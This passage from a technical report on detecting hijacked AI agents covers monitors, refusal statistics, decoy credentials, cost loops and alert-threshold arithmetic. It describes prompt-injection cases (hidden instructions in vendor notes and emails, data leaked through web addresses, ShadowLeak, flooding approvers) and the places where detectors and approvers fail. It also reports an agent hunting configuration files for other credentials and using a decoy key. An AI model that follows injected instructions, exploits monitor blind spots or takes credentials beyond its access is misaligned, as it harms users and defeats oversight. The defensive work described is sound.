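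An enforcement point can apply a sequence rule before harm occurs. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent has permission to read a database and to update a GitHub project. The system denies the update only because it follows a sensitive read and no exception applies.

Designers can also try to prevent the combination. Meta advises in its "Agents Rule of Two" that, within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The accounts agent needs all three. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* proposes a "fence" that revokes an agent's dangerous tools when it first reads untrusted input. In one of its case studies, an agent without the fence paid the attacker and then paid the real bill.

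A full fence would make the accounts agent useless because it would lose its mail tool at the start of every session. A weaker version could let the agent write only to addresses on file after it reads outside mail, and staff would answer the other four messages.

### When the recipient is approved

The sequence rule misses a theft in which the forbidden data goes to a permitted recipient. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the accounts agent's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has hidden an instruction in a vendor's note, which leads the agent to save the individual invoice lines in a file called report.csv. The auditor is the recipient when the agent proposes to send this file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all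 look acceptable, but the file contains raw rows that the user did not allow the agent to send.

One monitor detects when an agent is about to send out a file in violation of a user's restriction by recording which sources contributed to each file. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied only part of the material. Before the file leaves, the monitor compares its history with the restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the records have a gap, so that missing information isn't mistaken for evidence that the action is safe.

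The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in simulated tasks. When it could block actions, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 5.0% of cases, down from 43.3%. These results depend on a clear policy and a complete record of file operations. A restriction such as "summary totals only" is harder to check than a list of recipients, because even a legitimate summary comes from the raw rows.

### Destinations, and Gemini's outbound rules

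A destination check should cover every channel that can carry data, including web requests. An agent that opens a link can leak data in the address, for example by adding an account number after a question mark. Loading an external image can leak data the same way. Useful signals include a domain the agent has never contacted, an unusually long address, and ledger data in any part of a request.

The domain alone may not show whether an upload is abuse, because a company's private code repository and an attacker's public one can both be on GitHub. An allowlist that approves the whole site will permit uploads to either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Auto mode, which replaces approval requests with an automatic check, can therefore treat the same command differently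 depending on where the code will go.

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, published in November 2026, describes outbound rules that work behind several less predictable defences. In its example, a user asks Gemini to investigate a high electricity bill, and a fake promotional email contains hidden instructions to send private details to an outside link. The defences act in this order:

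1. Classifiers scan the email before it reaches the part of the system that plans the task.
2. Further checks look for injection as the model reads the email.
3. If both fail, fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

The outbound rules can block a link without identifying the email it came from as hostile. When they block a link from an email that the classifiers passed, that is a sign that the classifiers failed. If the outbound rules themselves failed, only a separate network log would show it, as a request to an address that should have been blocked.

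Gemini also runs code in isolated virtual machines. A component called Policy Guardian inspects commands and file changes, using fixed rules for routine cases and a language model for ambiguous ones. The Action Safety Agent compares a proposed external action with the user's request and the steps so far, and can ask for confirmation even if the user has chosen "Always allow". Google reports no failure rates for any of these controls, so its account supports the design but provides no figures for a risk register.

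### Refused actions

A refusal shows that the agent attempted something outside the rules, but not why. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. If the invented accounts agent makes three tool calls per session and its enforcement point has the same error rate, it will refuse 12 legitimate calls a day. An increase above 12 could have several causes, which the trace can help separate:

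| Cause of an increase | What the records are likely to show |
|---|---|
| Attack | The affected sessions read similar outside content, or one session tries several tools to reach the same target |
| Product change | Refusals start with a new model, prompt or tool version and affect many unrelated senders |
| Bad policy | Refusals start with a new rule version, and staff overrule most of them |

Mooney's detection rules flag spikes in failed calls, using the web status codes 401 (no valid credential) and 500 (server error). Policy refusals often return 403, which this search would miss, so a team should check which codes its own gateway uses. Mooney also recommends combining tool logs with identity records. For example, a surge of calls soon after several failed logins may indicate a stolen account rather than an injection.

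Repeated refusals in one session are stronger evidence of abuse than the daily total. Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks a person to decide. But persistence alone doesn't prove an attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for other routes after a refusal. A mistaken rule can easily produce three refusals in a row as the agent tries reasonable alternatives.

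The number of refusals can also fall to zero. If refusals occur independently at an average of λ a day, the chance of a day with none is e^(−λ). At 12 a day, this is about six in a million, so a day without refusals needs an immediate explanation. At one refusal every two days, 61% of days have none, and the chance of six such days in a row is about 5%.

When the enforcement point reports no refusals, its logs of allowed calls help explain why. If it logs as many allowed calls as the ledger and mail server receive, someone has probably loosened the rules. If those services log more calls than the enforcement point does, some calls may be bypassing it. If it sends no records at all, the log feed may have failed. Sending a harmless forbidden call every hour would test whether the enforcement point still refuses such calls and logs the refusals, without waiting for a real one.

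Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a refusal, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". The figure is a useful baseline for Gusto, but supporting Anthropic's conclusion would require checking how many of the refused actions were harmful.

### ClawSentry

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, use past refusals to judge later calls. Their open-source gateway, released in August, reviews new skills before an agent uses them and then checks each action. It scores six dimensions of risk:

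- how dangerous the tool is
- how sensitive the target is
- how dangerous the command is
- recent high-risk activity in the session
- how little the company trusts the agent or its workspace
- evidence of injection

In the high-security setting used for the tests, the scores combine like this:

base = 0.40 × max(tool, target, command) + 0.25 × session + 0.15 × trust risk

score = base × (1 + 0.70 × injection ÷ 3)

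A call that scores 2 for its target and 0 for everything else gets a total of 0.8, a medium risk. If the session also scores 2, the total rises to 1.3, a high risk. Strong evidence of injection, scored as 3, raises the total further to 2.21, a critical risk. Taking the maximum of the first three dimensions avoids counting one dangerous command three times.

The score helps decide how closely to review a call, though fixed rules can override it. The first tier of review uses rules without a language model. The second adds 25 attack patterns and a single review by a language model. In the third, a model investigates over several turns with read-only tools. The gateway records the capability and target of each refused action, so it can detect a second attempt through a different tool.

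On SkillsSafety, a benchmark of 155 tasks with malicious skills, attacks on five agents succeeded 33.5% to 49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and 9.1% to 15.0% with it. The rates without ClawSentry came from the benchmark's publication, not new runs. In a separate test on 60 of the tasks, removing the memory of refused actions raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 19.3%. Those percentages match 7 successes in 55 evaluated cases and 11 in 57, so chance could explain the difference.

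The agents completed 98.7% of 58 ordinary tasks with clean skills, but completion fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points on the SkillsSafety tasks. Much of this drop may be due to the attack itself. In another comparison of 60 tasks, one agent completed 50.0% with clean skills, 31.7% with poisoned skills and no defence, and 25.0% with poisoned skills and ClawSentry.

Wang and colleagues report how many reviews ClawSentry made, but not their prices or delays. Of 8,310 actions, 1,036 needed the second tier of review and 114 the third, so the gateway made 13.8 model requests per 100 actions. The attackers in both benchmarks didn't know about ClawSentry, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to later work, so the reported attack success rates are not upper limits for a risk register.

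### Approval rates and decision times

A high approval rate can mean that people have stopped reading permission requests, or that they read carefully and almost every request is safe. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier account. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But they may also reject plans because they prefer another design, rather than because they have noticed a danger.

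To test whether people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the decline during a session is a good reason to monitor how many requests each person receives.

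Decision time can help detect careless approvals, but only if it is measured from when the person opens the request. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. A dashboard based on that time would have made the reviews look more careful. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

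What the approver sees also affects both measures. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person six harmful and six harmless requests:

| Information on the screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
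| Arguments, the user's restrictions and a full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved the fewest harmful requests with the last screen but did not take the longest to decide, so a team should compare decision times only for the same screen. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half the requests were harmful, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than people at work would be.

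A sudden drop in approval requests is another warning sign, because users can switch the requests off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of the problems, and in 80 of those the user had enabled automatic approval. The log should therefore record whether a person approved each action or a standing permission allowed it.

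Attackers can also exploit an approver's fatigue by making the agent send many approval requests. In the tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding always succeeded against an imperfect approver when requests were not limited. With rate limits and a lockout after repeated denials, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time for most designs. Several requests for the same action after a denial should trigger an alert to someone other than the approver.

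### Decoy credentials and records

A decoy is a fake asset that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake accounts, files, database records and credentials as the traditional types. For the accounts agent, the company could add fake suppliers to the ledger and raise an alert when a session reads one.

The share of thefts that decoys catch depends on how broadly the attacker searches. If a ledger lists 2,000 suppliers and 20 are decoys, a query for 25 random suppliers has about a 22% chance of including a decoy. With 100 decoys, the chance is about 72%. A copy of the whole ledger always includes a decoy, while a query for a particular real supplier never does. A decoy alert is therefore good evidence of theft, but the absence of alerts means little unless the company knows what kind of thefts to expect.

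Placement matters even more for decoy credentials. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against language-model agents attacking a simulated records service. In two exploratory runs, the attacker ignored decoys that were off its route and used a real leaked key instead. In a later experiment, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a decoy, and the attacker used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions.

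The decoy didn't prevent any more thefts than removing the leak did. The attacker stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the sessions after the leak was removed, with or without a decoy. But the decoy did identify the attacker, and the system then revoked the attacker's access. These were small tests with two small models, and the attackers were independent agents rather than hijacked ones.

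One legitimate agent also found and used the decoy, even though its instructions contained the correct key. Anthropic describes an agent that behaved similarly in ordinary work, searching configuration files for other credentials after a login error. An agent that uses a decoy may therefore be overeager rather than hijacked, so a short suspension, such as the 15 minutes Ghifiardi used, is a sensible first response.

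Decoys can also reveal that an agent has leaked its prompt. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and only fake ones appear in the text the model reads. If a fake credential appears in a reply, the agent has disclosed part of its prompt. The study doesn't cover credentials in tool arguments, so a company should search outgoing tool calls for them too. A simple text search can still miss an encoded or reworded credential.

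### Loops and token spending

An agent in a loop may repeat the same call, retry a failing tool or keep adding text to its prompt. ClawSentry's default rules raise a session's risk after ten calls to one tool within five seconds, or 60 calls in total within a minute. Such thresholds catch fast loops but not an agent that makes one expensive call every minute for hours.

The number of calls can also understate the cost, because the client resends the earlier text with each model call. If every call adds t tokens to the prompt, n calls process this many input tokens:

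t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

A normal session of the accounts agent makes five model calls and processes 15t tokens. A loop that makes 100 calls, 20 times as many, processes 5,050t tokens, about 337 times as many. If a normal session costs five cents, which is also an invented number, the loop costs about $17. Discounts for repeated text may reduce that cost, but tokens and money are still better measures than the number of calls.

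The company needs a spending limit on each session and another on the whole agent. A loop that spends $17 in one session raises the day's spending from $50 to about $67, which might look like a busy day, but a $1 session limit would stop it early. An attacker who sends 5,000 ordinary-looking emails would stay under that limit in every session and still add $250 to the day's total, so only the limit on the whole agent would stop the attack.

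*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) sets one token limit for each part of a task and another for the whole run. When a request exceeds either limit, the system records the reason and suspends the work. Restarting the agent or renaming part of the task doesn't provide more tokens.

Either an attack or an ordinary software fault can push an agent over its budget, so a budget alert alone doesn't establish an attack. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's costs, cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets. Repeated calls after the same outside email suggest an attack, while loops that begin with a software update in unrelated sessions suggest a fault.

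A spending limit on the whole agent also gives an attacker a way to stop the service. If an attacker sends 5,000 emails and exhausts the accounts agent's daily budget, legitimate suppliers get no replies until someone raises the limit. A separate budget for known suppliers would keep most of the work going, and a sudden rise in spending on unknown senders would show where the problem began.

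## False alarms, missed attacks and where to set the threshold

Any rule that can detect a hijacked agent will sometimes fire on ordinary work. A detector's recall is the share of hostile sessions that raise an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary sessions that do. An analyst reviewing alerts mainly wants to know the detector's precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are hostile, which is probably very low for most agents.

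### From the false-alarm rate to precision

If b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, real alerts make up a share rb of all sessions, and false alerts make up f(1 − b). Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives

precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

The hypothetical accounts agent handles 365,000 sessions a year, of which 180 are hostile. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 162 true alerts and about 3,650 false ones. Its precision would be about 4%, and the analyst would get about ten false alerts a day.

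Better recall would barely raise precision, which would be only 4.7% even if the detector caught every hostile session. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 31%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,250 ordinary sessions.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. With 70% recall and the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alerts would fall only to 58%. Axelsson also cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which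 suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. At the time, no one had run such experiments with security staff.

Under the earlier assumptions, those 180 hostile sessions lead to about 0.24 hijacks a year. A rule designed to detect only hijacks, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would raise about 17,000 false alerts for each real one. A failure signal therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate or a way to check each alert with very little effort.

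### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

The data company Snowflake has published one of the few reviews of alerts from real agent work. Its detector reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions and looks mainly for people who use agents for cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from a snapshot of internal data. They confirmed 21 as detections, classed 2 as candidates and found that 26 needed more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

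Precision in this group was therefore at least 3.4%, and at most 8% if every unresolved case was real. The similarity to the accounts agent's 4% is a coincidence. The review shows that nine out of ten alerts on real work can be false, even when the detector reads the full sequence of actions.

Most of the false alarms came from work that looks like an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences. *StepGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in the 307 false positives of a guard that checks individual steps. Harmless uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6% of these, and suspicious content that the agent handled safely accounted for another 25.7%.

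Missed attacks can have the same cause. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its auto mode had allowed and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's history. Recording who authorised what may therefore improve a detector more than extending its list of dangerous commands.

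We can't calculate the detector's recall from Snowflake's review, because nobody reviewed the sessions the detector did not flag. Suppose there were 100,000 such sessions. If 100 of them contained misuse, recall was about 17%, but if only one did, recall was about 95%. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because calculating it requires the total number of ordinary sessions.

Snowflake also says the figures do not measure accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved. A company with different users would have a different base rate, so the detector's precision would also differ.

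In its plans for the next phase, Snowflake mentions an accuracy of 98.2% with fast decision models. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it can be very misleading when attacks are rare. For the accounts agent, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.95% accurate.

### High scores that hide a useless detector

Many detectors give each session a score, and the team sets the threshold above which a score raises an alert. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a random hostile session scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

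Suppose every hostile session scores higher than 98% of ordinary sessions but lower than the other 2%. The AUC is a high 0.98, but the team would have to accept 20 false alerts a day to catch any attack on the accounts agent. If the team had time to review only four alerts a day, it would miss every attack.

Real detectors have milder versions of this problem. In Liu's tests, the detector Sheltron had an AUC of 0.86 on tool outputs from AgentDojo. When Liu also gave it the user's request, the AUC rose to 0.91, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

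A high AUC can also depend on the test set. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which the detector Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another set. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a classifier that uses a model's internal values to detect malicious banners in screenshots. It reached an AUC of 0.998, but when they replaced the malicious text with random characters, they could not show that it distinguished the malicious banners from the random ones. It may have learned to detect any banner, in which case it would raise many false alarms on ordinary web pages. The test had only 20 attacked pages, so the classifier may still have a moderate ability to recognise malicious text.

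A team should instead ask for recall at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. Even 1% is too high for the accounts agent, and a small test can't show that a detector's rate is much lower. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's agent tests, flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.9%. To show that the rate is below one in 2,250, the team would need to run the detector on about 6,750 ordinary sessions, a week's worth for the accounts agent, without a false alarm.

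### How often guardrails interrupt ordinary tasks

Guardrails for agents vary widely in how much harmless work they flag. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested an audit in which a language model plans the tools, arguments and order of steps that a user's request needs, and ordinary code checks each call against that plan. In replayed AgentDojo runs of an older model, the audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3% but also flagged 40.4% of harmless tasks.

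*TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through conversation, compares a lenient defence, Tool-Guard, with a stricter one, Policy-Guard. Policy-Guard blocked 20.7% to 57.5% of hostile calls, against 5.0% to 25.0% for Tool-Guard. It also blocked far more calls in harmless conversations, though some of those blocks were justified. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that check recorded runs against formal rules. These monitors catch most attacks but fire on 29.3% of harmless runs.

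| Guardrail | Harmless work flagged or blocked | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 0.4% | Tool calls |
| Horizon-Labs on τ-bench | 1.6% | Tasks |
| Tool-Guard | 0% to 5.9% | Calls that change data |
| Policy-Guard | 18.4% to 38.3% | Calls that change data |
| PIGuard on τ-bench | 20.9% | Tasks |
| Formal monitors | 29.3% | Runs |
| Shavit's full audit | 40.4% | Tasks |

It matters whether a false alarm rate is measured per call or per task, because a task with many calls has many chances to trigger a false alarm. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, which was enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. If errors are independent, auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4% per call would interrupt 18% of tasks that need 50 calls. It would also produce a refusal in 10% of sessions with about 26 calls each, even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. Anthropic reports refusals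 in the same share of sessions for its customer Gusto.

A guardrail may also be less useful on a more robust model. In a small pilot with a newer model, Shavit found that none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence. With that model, the audit might raise just as many false alarms but would have far fewer hijacks to stop.

### Choosing the threshold

According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alert is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. A company can find a point in between by comparing the cost of reviewing alerts with the losses those reviews prevent.

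Suppose the accounts agent's analyst takes 15 minutes to check an alert and costs $80 an hour, so each alert costs $20. Suppose also that the outbound rule fails half the time after a hijack, so the company faces 0.12 thefts a year. An early warning saves $450,000 per theft, as before, so perfect detection would save $54,000 a year. The next table compares four thresholds for one detector, again with invented rates.

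| False-alarm rate | Recall | Analyst hours a year | Cost of review | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 953 | $76,200 | $48,600 | −$27,600 |
| 0.2% | 75% | 216 | $17,300 | $40,500 | $23,200 |
| 0.05% | 50% | 68 | $5,400 | $27,000 | $21,600 |
| 0.01% | 25% | 20 | $1,600 | $13,500 | $11,900 |

The threshold with the highest recall loses money. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while

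extra recall × avoidable loss > extra alerts × cost per alert

Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.2% avoids another $13,500 in losses and adds about $11,800 in review costs, so it is narrowly worth doing. Raising it further to 1% avoids another $8,100 in losses but adds about $58,900 in review costs.

Analyst time can also limit the choice of threshold. If the company has only 100 hours a year for this agent, it has to choose 0.05%, because a lower threshold would produce more alerts than its analysts could read.

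The best threshold depends heavily on the other controls. If the outbound rule fails only 10% of the time after a hijack, the avoidable loss falls to $10,800 a year, and only the strictest threshold in the table saves more than it costs. A company that improves its outbound rule should therefore reconsider its alert threshold.

The table probably makes the lower thresholds look better than they are, because its figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that the detector catches thefts as often as it catches clumsy attempts, but skilled attackers may avoid it. The second is that the analyst recognises every real attack, but an analyst who has seen ten false alerts a day for months may dismiss a real one.

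Repeated attempts are another reason to prefer a strict threshold. With 25% recall per session, a campaign of 15 attempts has about a 99% chance of raising at least one alert if the detector's misses are independent. The company can then block the sender before a later attempt works. But one attacker's emails will probably resemble each other, so a detector that misses the first is more likely to miss the rest.

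### Adding a second stage of review

A second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flags, so the first can be fast and flag too many. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
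| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. As an illustration, if the accounts agent had the same false-alarm rates and the miss rates for overeager actions, adding the second stage would raise its precision from about 0.5% to 9%.

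How much a second stage helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the accounts agent's detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, passes its alerts to a reviewer. Tested alone on random sessions, the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones and correctly flags 95% of attacks. The reviewer confirms 154 of the 162 true alerts in every row of this table:

| First-stage false alarms that the reviewer also confirms | Correlation between their false alarms | False alerts a year | Precision |
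|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 182 | 46% |
| 20% | 0.07 | 730 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.21 | 1,824 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.44 | 3,648 | 4% |

A correlation of only 0.21 removes most of the benefit, because the reviewer receives only the few sessions that were hard for the first stage to classify. The reviewer's error rate on random sessions is a poor guide to its error rate on these, so the company should test the second stage on sessions that the first has flagged. Anthropic's two stages receive the same material, so some of their errors are probably correlated. Its 0.4% already includes that effect, because Anthropic measured both stages together.

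Shavit's second stage kept nearly all the true alerts but cleared few false ones. A reasoning model reviewed the flagged calls and cleared 22% to 32% of the harmless ones, depending on the version of the audit. In the full audit, it cleared only one of 238 hostile calls. Shavit withheld tool outputs from the model to protect it from injection, so the model couldn't check where an argument came from. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

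People's errors can be correlated with a classifier's too. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, described earlier, the paid testers rejected 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the 937 it blocked. If the testers had reviewed only the commands that auto mode allowed, the total caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. If every block had needed a tester's agreement, the total would have fallen to 13%. Security analysts would probably do better than these testers, but a company shouldn't assume they catch everything.

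### Combining signals, allowlists and baselines

Requiring two independent signals to fire before alerting can greatly raise precision. Suppose the company adds a second signal to the accounts agent, with 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and alerts only when both fire. False alerts fall from about 3,650 to 36 a year, and precision rises to 69%. But recall falls to 45%, so the company misses more than half the hostile sessions. Alerting when either signal fires raises recall to 95% but nearly doubles the false alerts.

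Combining signals helps only if they carry different information. Shavit added the audit's scores to a detector that learns each user's normal behaviour, to detect when someone else took over a session. At a 5% false-alarm rate, recall for takeovers fell from 24.2% to 19.5%. The audit checks whether a call fits the current request, and an intruder who makes the request can easily satisfy that check.

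A company can also wait for a second alert about the same sender before acting. At a 0.05% false-alarm rate, the accounts agent raises 182 false alerts a year. If each were equally likely to come from any of 2,000 suppliers, only about eight suppliers would cause two or more. But the first attempt may already have worked by then, and an attacker can use a new address each time.

Allowlists reduce false alarms by exempting work that is normal for a role. Shavit exempted 44 tools that only read the user's own data, which cut the share of harmless tasks that were flagged from 40.4% to 31.6% without letting more attacks reach a harmful step. But when Shavit also exempted a tool that opens web pages, attack success at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because data can be sent out in a web address.

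People also tend to make allowlists too broad. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as permissive. Auto mode ignores such rules. Exempting a whole role is risky for the same reason. Snowflake could remove many false alarms by exempting its security staff, but anyone who hijacked one of their agents would then be monitored less closely, and that agent probably has unusually broad access.

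Baseline detectors compare an agent with its own past behaviour. In Shavit's tests, they caught only 7% to 12% of hijacked calls at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 76% for the audit. They also need a long history, and one version did little better than chance in sessions of about 20 calls. The accounts agent makes only three tool calls per session, so its baseline would have to cover many sessions. Axelsson notes that an attacker can also gradually train the system to treat hostile activity as normal.

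### Blocking and alerting

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the accounts agent's detector wrongly flags ten sessions a day, whether it blocks them or only raises alerts. If it only raises alerts, the analyst spends two and a half hours a day checking them. If it blocks the sessions, ten suppliers don't get an answer, and the analyst also spends time on them if someone has to release each message.

Blocking an action is less disruptive when the agent can find another way to finish its task. Anthropic's auto mode gives the agent a reason for each refusal, so a false block usually results in one retry. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI uses for its coding agent Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the system denied seven. The agent found a safer route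 in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the denials were mistakes.

Other agents recover less well. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails in 300 runs of a coding agent. The guardrails made 129 runs safer, but in 55 runs they kept the agent from finishing some harmless work.

Blocking can also make an agent complete far fewer tasks without preventing any attacks. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, Progent cut the agent's completion rate on mail and calendar tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%, although no attack on those tasks had succeeded without it. The completion rate on banking tasks stayed at 31.9%. A company should therefore decide separately for each kind of task what to block.

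The accounts agent's sequence rule fires on four messages a day to recipients outside the company's records. If it catches all of the 0.12 thefts a year, only about one alert in 12,000 is a real theft. Checking all 1,460 alerts costs $29,200 a year, while the thefts would cost $60,000, so the rule is worth having despite its very low precision. If the outbound rule fails only 10% of the time after a hijack, the thefts would cost $12,000 a year and the sequence rule would no longer pay for itself.

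Whether to hold those messages or send them and check afterwards depends on how quickly the damage occurs. If a quick warning after a theft prevents 90% of the loss, holding the messages saves only another $6,000 a year, or about $4 per message. Holding them isn't worth it if the delay costs more than that per message. If a warning prevents only 20% of the loss, holding saves another $48,000 a year, or about $33 per message.

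With either choice, the staff who check these messages would see a real theft about once every eight years. They can't be expected to stay suspicious for that long, so the check should work even when nobody suspects anything, for example by requiring a call to the supplier on the number in the company's own records.

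## Checking that signals still work and revising the estimate

The hypothetical accounts agent should be hijacked about 0.24 times a year, or about once every four years, so a signal that detects hijacks will usually be silent even when everything works. Silence can mean that nobody attacked, that a control stopped the attacks, or that the sensor has failed.

Waiting longer does little to separate a live sensor from a dead one. With 90% recall, a live signal would stay silent for six months about 90% of the time, and a dead one would always stay silent. If the company began with a 5% suspicion that its signal was dead, six quiet months should raise that suspicion only to about 5.5%. Attack signals and health signals provide much better evidence:

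| Attack signals | Health signals | What the absence of failure signals suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Some | Good | The controls are probably stopping attacks, at least the kinds that the signals recognise |
| None | Good | Few attacks arrived, or none that any signal recognises |
| Some or none | Bad | Nothing, until someone repairs the sensor |

### Three health checks

A heartbeat is a small record that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. The accounts agent's client could send one every five minutes, and the central log could raise an alarm after three are missed. The alarm has to come from the receiving end, because a crashed client can't report its own crash. The heartbeat should also pass through the same collector and rules as the real records. Otherwise it may keep arriving after the real records have stopped.

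Counting dropped and unparsed records helps show whether every record arrived and whether the detection rules can read them, which a heartbeat can't do. If the client numbers its records, the central log can count the missing numbers. For example, if the last record of the day is number 7,000 and the log holds 6,950 records, 50 are missing, and the company can look for the sessions they came from.

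Unparsed records are easier to overlook than missing ones because they still arrive. A renamed field can stop a rule from firing, so the company should count the records that the parser rejects and also check that every record of a mail call has a recipient that the rule can read.

The third check compares two independent logs of the same action. Daily totals are a start, but a missing record can cancel out a duplicate, so it is better to match individual message identifiers. Suppose 980 messages appear in both the mail server's log and the gateway's, another 10 appear only in the mail server's, and 5 only in the gateway's. If the two logs lose records independently, the number missing from both is about

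10 × 5 ÷ 980 = 0.05 a day

That is one message every 20 days. The true number could be much higher if both logs pass through a collector that sometimes overflows, since an overflow would drop the same message from both.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list misconfigured logging among the weaknesses of deployed systems and delayed detection among the resulting risks. A correctly configured sensor can also miss an attack if it is in the wrong place. Matsuoka describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that researchers reported in June 2025. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, a malicious email could make it send inbox data to an attacker. The request left from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the customer's browser or device logs, even though heartbeats from those devices would have been normal. The provider fixed the flaw in August, and there was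 no evidence of a public campaign against users.

### Seeded attacks

A seeded attack is a harmless test attack that the defender sends through the live system to see whether the signal fires. It can reveal a sensor that is running in the wrong place, because the expected alert never comes. For the accounts agent, a test could work like this:

1. Choose a technique from the risk register and write down which signal should detect it, and how soon. Here the technique is theft of ledger data by email, and the deadline is one hour.
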